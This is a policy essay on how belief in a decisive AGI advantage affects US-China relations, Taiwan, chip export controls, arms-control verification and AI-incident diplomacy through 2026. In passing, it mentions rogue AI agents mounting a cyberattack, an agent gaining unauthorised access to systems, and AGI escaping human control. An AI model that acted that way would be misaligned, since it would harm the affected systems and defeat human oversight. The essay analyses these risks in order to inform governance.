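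The United States could face the same problem in reverse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four RAND sessions in which participants acted as the president's most senior security advisers during a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants' response depended heavily on finding out who or what was behind the attack.

It would help if laboratories gave governments early notice of large hacking tests and marked their agents' traffic so that others could recognise it. Officials could also agree in advance on whom to call, perhaps through the channel for AI talks that, according to CNAS (2026), the American and Chinese leaders told their representatives to set up in May. These steps would not rule out deception, but a warning sent before an accident is much easier to believe than an explanation given afterwards.

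### Taiwan

The United States and China could go to war over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AGI. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) notes growing concern that China may use force or coercion to annex the island. AI gives both countries another reason to care about Taiwan, because Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's.

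TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in which both teams expect AGI to bring unimaginable power. The American team blocks all chip exports to China, and the moderator rules that this makes a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The ruling is an assumption, not a result, but there is a reasonable argument for it. As long as China can buy chips that depend on Taiwanese factories, it would lose that supply if a war destroyed the factories. Once the United States blocks those exports, most of the loss would fall on the Americans and their allies.

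A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan could narrow the American lead in computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has 10 units of computing power and adds 5 a year from Taiwan, while China has 2 and adds 1 a year from its own factories. After three years of peace, the Americans lead by 25 to 5. If a war stops production in Taiwan at the start, they lead by only 10 to 5. If China also relied on Taiwan for its chips, the war would leave the Americans ahead by 10 to 2, the same five-to-one ratio as in peacetime.

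Allowing some chip sales, as the Trump administration did with the H200, therefore gives Beijing a small additional reason to keep the peace. It also helps China build better AI, so an American official who expects the first AGI to be decisive will probably think the sales do more harm than good.

Capturing Taiwan's chip factories would be much less useful to China than it might seem. They rely on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, along with foreign materials, software and spare parts, so production could stop even if the buildings survived. People who run the game Intelligence Rising have found that disrupting the chip supply in the game slows AI progress without stopping it, and makes the rivalry less stable. A real war would bring China lost trade, huge casualties and possibly a nuclear exchange. Chips alone would be a poor reason to start one, but they could persuade leaders who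 were already considering it.

Belief in the prize would also affect how each side interpreted the other's moves. If Beijing blockaded Taiwan to punish a president it considered separatist, officials in Washington who expected AGI within a year might think it was trying to cut off America's chip supply before the decisive training run. If Washington stockpiled chips or moved TSMC engineers to Arizona, Beijing might conclude that the Americans were preparing for war. It might also conclude that the Americans would soon have less reason to defend the island, and decide to wait.

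## What belief in the prize does to cooperation on safety

Washington and Beijing would both lose if an AGI escaped control or if they went to war over who got it first, so both could gain by agreeing to limits. But each would have to be confident that the other was keeping to them, and a government expects more cheating from its rival the more it thinks AGI is worth.

### Why a bigger prize needs closer inspection

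Arms races, like wars, are puzzling because they cost both sides a great deal, and two governments could in principle save the money by negotiating whatever outcome the race would have produced. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why governments seldom do this, using a model in which one state can arm in secret while another watches for it.

In each period the first state can pay a cost, k, to try to arm, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If the attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. G is how much better off the first state would be if it succeeded than if the other side caught and punished it. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer for good behaviour, which comes from what the two sides save by not racing or fighting. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the state keeps its promise if

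[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

The left side is the chance that cheating ends the agreement, multiplied by the reward the cheat would lose. The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. The table uses invented values, 1 for S and 0.1 for k, to show how good detection has to be.

| Gain from successful cheating (G) | Chance that an attempt succeeds in one period (λ) | Detection needed (τ) |
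|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 33% |
| 8 | 10% | 67% |
| 10 | 10% | 89% |
| 5 | 20% | 88% |

Doubling the prize from 5 to 10 raises the necessary chance of detection from a third to almost nine in ten. Making success easier has nearly the same effect (last row), so inspections would have to improve as AGI got closer.

The inspecting government also has to guess at G, because G depends on what the other side believes. If American officials are convinced that Beijing sees AGI as decisive, they will demand near-certain detection, even if Beijing only wants more productive factories.

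### When inspectors see too much

Close inspection can also endanger the inspected state, because inspectors who can confirm that a military base holds no forbidden missiles also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use that information to attack or rearm. If the inspected state in the example would tolerate inspections with at most a 60 per cent chance of catching it cheating, the two sides could reach an agreement when G is 5, but not when it is 8.

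Belief in a decisive prize probably makes inspection more necessary and states less willing to allow it. An inspector at an AI laboratory might learn training methods that would save a rival months of work, or find flaws that a saboteur could use. A government that thinks a few months could decide the contest will guard those secrets closely.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington. An AI laboratory that turned inspectors away might likewise be protecting only its methods.

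Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreements of the period limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases, which also include the Cold War, account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. The theory therefore covers some very important rivalries, though that doesn't show that the trade-off caused every failure to agree. Hostility alone seems a poor explanation, because states have managed to control arms when relations were tense as well as when they were good, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks.

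The model also implies that an agreement would always be possible if inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating. This would hold however great the temptation to cheat, even if the cheat could quickly acquire a decisive weapon. With perfect monitoring, the other state would learn of the cheating immediately and could respond as well as it would have without an agreement. Until then, both would have saved the money they would have spent on racing.

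A decisive prize would not by itself make agreement impossible, but each side would have to detect violations very quickly. If the United States stopped work on AGI under an agreement and took six months to discover that China had resumed, it would be six months further behind than if it had never stopped.

### The arms-control "dead zone"

How much inspectors have to see depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely a country's economy and armed forces use them. Inspectors have to look closely when the two uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, they will see much that is unrelated to the inspection.

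| | Few, specialised uses | Uses throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: states rely on spying or limited inspections |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear technology: states have accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites: the "dead zone", with almost no agreements |

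Nuclear power plants are hard to distinguish from the early stages of a weapons programme, but inspecting them reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal civil nuclear technology. They did not mention any wider military risk, and they saw an advantage in letting the Soviets confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

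In the late 1980s American officials thought that a ban on anti-satellite weapons would need on-site inspection, but they feared what Soviet inspectors would learn about other American forces, and the talks failed. In the same period the two governments agreed on detailed inspections of missiles, so the failure over satellites had more to do with the technology than with general mistrust.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Civilian and military systems may run on the same chips and be distinguishable only by their code. AI is also spreading into so many weapons and businesses that access to the code could expose secrets far beyond the subject of an agreement. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they therefore reject proposals to regulate advanced models through a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are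 not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

One proposal from 2023 is that governments might do better to regulate behaviour than to limit capabilities. Governments can forbid a kind of attack without knowing what software their rivals own. But they usually discover a violation only after the damage is done, which would be too late if a rival expected to use its AGI once, decisively.

### A cartel for military AI

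Vaynman and Volpe also suggest making military AI easier to recognise. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would agree on common standards for the AI in weapons. Military systems might carry a cryptographic mark, use distinctive hardware or keep records that let an auditor follow their decisions. To spread these standards, the cartel would require other countries to adopt them before buying its members' military AI.

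Companies might join a safety agreement for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because companies could have lost $600 million a year if they were shut out of regulated markets. Governments are large customers for AI and could apply similar pressure.

A mark would identify only weapons whose owners wanted to follow the rules. Vaynman and Volpe would add regular audits, and they expect early standards to make later deception harder, much as Iran's nuclear work was harder to hide because the country had already accepted safeguards. But the cartel would not limit the development of AGI. A commercial laboratory could still build a system that escaped control, or one that a government later turned to military use.

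The cartel also depends on the prize being modest. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. In a footnote, they add that cooperation may become impossible if being first gives one state a massive advantage it could use to eliminate its adversaries. Leaders' belief in such an advantage could have the same effect, even if they were wrong. If Beijing thought the first AGI would be decisive, it would have little reason to help make secret projects harder to hide.

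### Counting chips instead of inspecting models

In the same collection, Miles Brundage is more hopeful about verification because he focuses on the hardware. Training the most advanced models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Only a few companies make these chips, and the data centres they need are too large to hide easily. Each chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second, so inspectors who know how many chips a country has and what most of them are doing can work out how much computing power remains for a secret project. Brundage calls this "dark compute".

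Brundage admits that rented foreign chips and more efficient algorithms make the count less reliable. Outside observation is also unlikely to show whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. He hopes that secure hardware could confirm facts about a model without revealing the model. For the combination of hardware and software checks, he cites *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford study he co-wrote with Ben Harack, Robert Trager and others.

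Inspectors could miss a small share of a country's chips and still leave enough dark compute to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. The other 10,000 would make a cluster almost five times the size of the one DeepSeek said it used for V3. To reduce the remainder to DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, inspectors would have to account for about 99.8 per cent.

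Leaving 10,000 hidden chips could still be tolerable if the most advanced training runs needed 100,000 chips for three months. Repeating such a run in secret on the hidden chips would take two and a half years, which would give inspectors time to find it. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10,000 chips could do the work of 100,000 after about two years. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the number of hidden chips they allowed.

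Brundage and the two political scientists disagree less than they appear to. The dead zone is an obstacle to any agreement that permits civilian AI and forbids military AI, because inspectors would have to tell them apart. A limit on all very large training runs avoids that problem. Coe and Vaynman argue similarly that a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, which takes a few large plants, is easier to verify than a ban on turning that material into weapons, which a state can do quickly in many places. Large training runs are more like producing the material than turning it into weapons.

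Such a limit would also restrict the systems expected to produce medicines and economic growth. A government could accept this if it feared the systems above the limit more than it wanted them. Coe and Vaynman expect closed states to find inspections more threatening than open states do, since foreigners could learn more that the government was hiding. Inspections would therefore be a greater risk for China than for the United States, although American companies also have valuable secrets to lose.

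Brundage suggests enforcing an agreement by making access to new chips conditional on good behaviour, with remote off-switches for confirmed violations. If American companies made the chips and Washington controlled the switches, Beijing would be giving its rival power over its AI industry, so it would probably prefer to build its own chips. Brundage notes that separate supply chains would make chips harder to count and reduce both countries' incentives to negotiate.

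He sees more immediate common ground in protecting the most advanced systems from theft by terrorists and smaller states. Washington and Beijing might each prefer the other's laboratories to be secure, just as each would prefer its rival to have good control of its nuclear weapons. That seems plausible for a country content with its position, but not for one that hopes to catch up by stealing a model.

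### From Woodside to Lima

The American and Chinese governments have attempted little cooperation on AI safety. They first discussed AI's dangers at a high level in November 2023, when President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI. The two sides agreed to send delegations to Switzerland the following year.

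American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Four participants told a newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, later said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits "as being a trap".

He also said that China's leaders were less convinced than Americans that AGI was coming, so the danger of losing control of it seemed abstract to them. If so, their doubt was part of the problem in Geneva. A government that doubts AGI will be powerful has little reason to race for it or to bargain over its risks. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that China was as uninterested as it claimed. He thinks that China fell behind because it lacked computing power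 and that its engineers follow American work closely.

American officials were also suspicious. Washington had made trade and cybersecurity agreements with Beijing that it came to regard as bad for American companies. The Los Angeles Times describes a familiar pattern in which China says it is behind and uses that to ask for concessions. Beijing could therefore see American talk of danger as a tactic to hold China back, while Washington could see China's indifference as a tactic to win concessions.

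Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their accounts of the meeting. It left them free to use AI in other parts of a nuclear command system, such as analysing warnings of an attack, and it included no inspections. It was easy to agree on because neither leader had much to gain by giving that decision to a machine. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the temptation to cheat was so low that the agreement needed almost no monitoring.

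### After Mythos

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but says it showed little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. The Los Angeles Times reported that the model's ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. Before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May, officials quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel, though a senior American official said its form was still undecided.

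Mythos showed that advanced AI could be dangerous, which gave the two governments something to discuss, but it also made the prize look larger. Remler said the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the think tank CSIS, said there was almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a "winner-takes-all race".

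The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit announced that Trump and Xi wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". "Strategic stability" is a term from nuclear strategy, but here it referred to relations in general, including trade. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, welcomed the meeting for moving AI into a more pragmatic dialogue. But in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, American and other specialists called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

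In the following months, Chinese state media and commentators interpreted Washington's interest in talks as weakness. They said the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI because it feared losing the race, after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in July (Asia Times, 2026). An American offer to talk could thus confirm suspicions in Beijing that the United States is confident of its lead and setting a trap, or the opposite suspicion that it is afraid of losing.

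The leaders met again in Washington in late September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that both governments then announced they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". That claim is much less well established than the agreement on a channel, which both governments published.

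The two governments still had to decide what to report through the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that they would likely use it if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to systems in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report such incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident had to be before they shared it. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to cover events that caused real harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

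The transparency–security trade-off applies here too, though on a smaller scale. If an escaped agent used an unknown software flaw, a useful warning might have to disclose it. Triolo said the channel's survival would depend on how the governments protected sensitive information. A government that thinks it is months from a decisive lead would be tempted to say as little as possible, or to wait too long to call.

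Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that U.S.-China relations would allow. He said the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicated any talks on cooperation.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Three days earlier, the United States had tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips.

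The next day Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go much further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

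VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Global Times (2026), a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, carried an account from the state news agency, Xinhua, in which Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. He did not mention military decisions. His words fit what Bessent described, but they could equally refer to preventing AI from escaping control, and Xi had been making the general point since 2023.

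| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | From one side only |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | People keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Washington, September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents; faster work on military crisis communications | The White House: both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No written agreement on military AI | Bessent: people involved in all military decisions made by AI. Trump: "joint guardrails" |

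Even Bessent's version leaves the main terms undefined. An officer who has three seconds to approve each target a machine proposes is "involved" in the decision but has little control over it. Bessent's first sentence also covers any military decision, while his second covers only major actions. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

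An agreement to keep people in military decisions would be very hard to verify. A missile launched by a person looks the same as one launched by a program, and the proof of which one decided would be inside the attacker's command system. The agreement therefore depends on both governments wanting to keep it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide and act faster than their enemies. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. If either government comes to believe that removing people from decisions would win a war, it will have a strong reason to break the agreement and a good chance of doing so unnoticed.

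The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they issued a joint text there that mentioned military decisions, it would be the simplest evidence that Beijing shared Bessent's understanding.

### The race as an argument at home

Back in Washington, Trump told reporters about the "joint guardrails" and then said, "But whoever wins SI wins." He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

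These positions are compatible as long as the guardrails do not slow anyone down. Bessent made the same distinction in his interview, saying that human control of military decisions had nothing to do with competition and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. By that standard, an incident channel is acceptable because it does not reduce the American lead, but a limit on training runs is unacceptable however much it would improve safety.

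Others draw the opposite conclusion from the speed of progress. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic could take only the first step alone, and it committed to doing so unilaterally.

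On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they were. He asked researchers to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, replied by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

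Both camps rely on claims about how powerful AI will become. Trump and Bessent treat that power as the reason to stay ahead, while Ansari treats it as the reason to stop. Amodei is between the two. He wants to slow frontier AI development but also values an American lead, and he argues that a secure lead makes restraint easier.

### Whether a secure lead makes restraint easier

Some supporters of racing point out that a country two years ahead could spend six months testing a model and still be first. Chip controls might then improve safety as well as help the leader compete, by keeping the follower far enough behind that the leader has time to be careful.

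Whether this works depends on who has to agree. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed.

| Arrangement | The lead a year later | Who has a reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Both carry on | 12 months | Nobody has to agree to anything |
| The leader pauses alone for six months | 6 months | The leader, if it thinks six months is too short a lead |
| Both stop where they are | 12 months | The follower, who would stay behind |
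| Both stop at the level the leader has already reached | None | The leader, who would lose its advantage |

A secure lead helps most with the second arrangement, which doesn't need the follower's consent. Amodei is right about that case. But the leader still has to choose to use the time for safety, and a company or government that has been told leads grow by themselves may prefer to extend its lead instead.

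Negotiated restraint is harder. A follower that thinks AGI will be decisive would see stopping where it is as accepting permanent weakness, while a leader that thinks the same will not let the follower catch up. Their demands move further apart as the lead grows. Sullivan's remark about traps suggests how Beijing would receive the third arrangement, particularly if it came with tighter chip controls. China's leaders could also reply that the leading country creates the danger and should therefore stop first.

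Nuclear arms control partly supports this pessimism. Vaynman and Volpe observe that China seems unwilling to consider limits until it has caught up with the United States. But countries that were behind have sometimes accepted limits that kept them behind. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five that the United States and Britain each had. The alternative was a shipbuilding race against a far richer America. The smaller fleet could still defend Japan's home waters, partly because the Americans and the British agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. At the end of 1934, Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

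The comparison suggests that a follower would accept second place in AI only if it expected to lose an open race anyway and believed second place was safe. A very secure American lead might meet the first condition. The second depends on whether China's leaders think their nuclear weapons would still protect them, and on what the United States offered in return, such as a share of the benefits or limits on military use. Telling Beijing that the winner takes everything makes the second condition much harder to meet.

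China's position in late 2026 does not seem to fit the first condition either. By McGuire's account, China is close enough to hope to catch up. A lead of that size gives American companies a reason to hurry and China a reason not to settle.

Political change might alter this faster than technology does. Vaynman's later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible. A government unsure who will lead its rival in three years may want to secure limits while it can.

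A unilateral American pause could influence Beijing, but only if Chinese officials could verify it. From outside, a laboratory that has stopped training models is hard to distinguish from one that is still training them but no longer announces its results. Washington would have to let foreigners confirm what American chips were doing, and a government that expected the first AGI to bring a decisive advantage would be reluctant to allow that.
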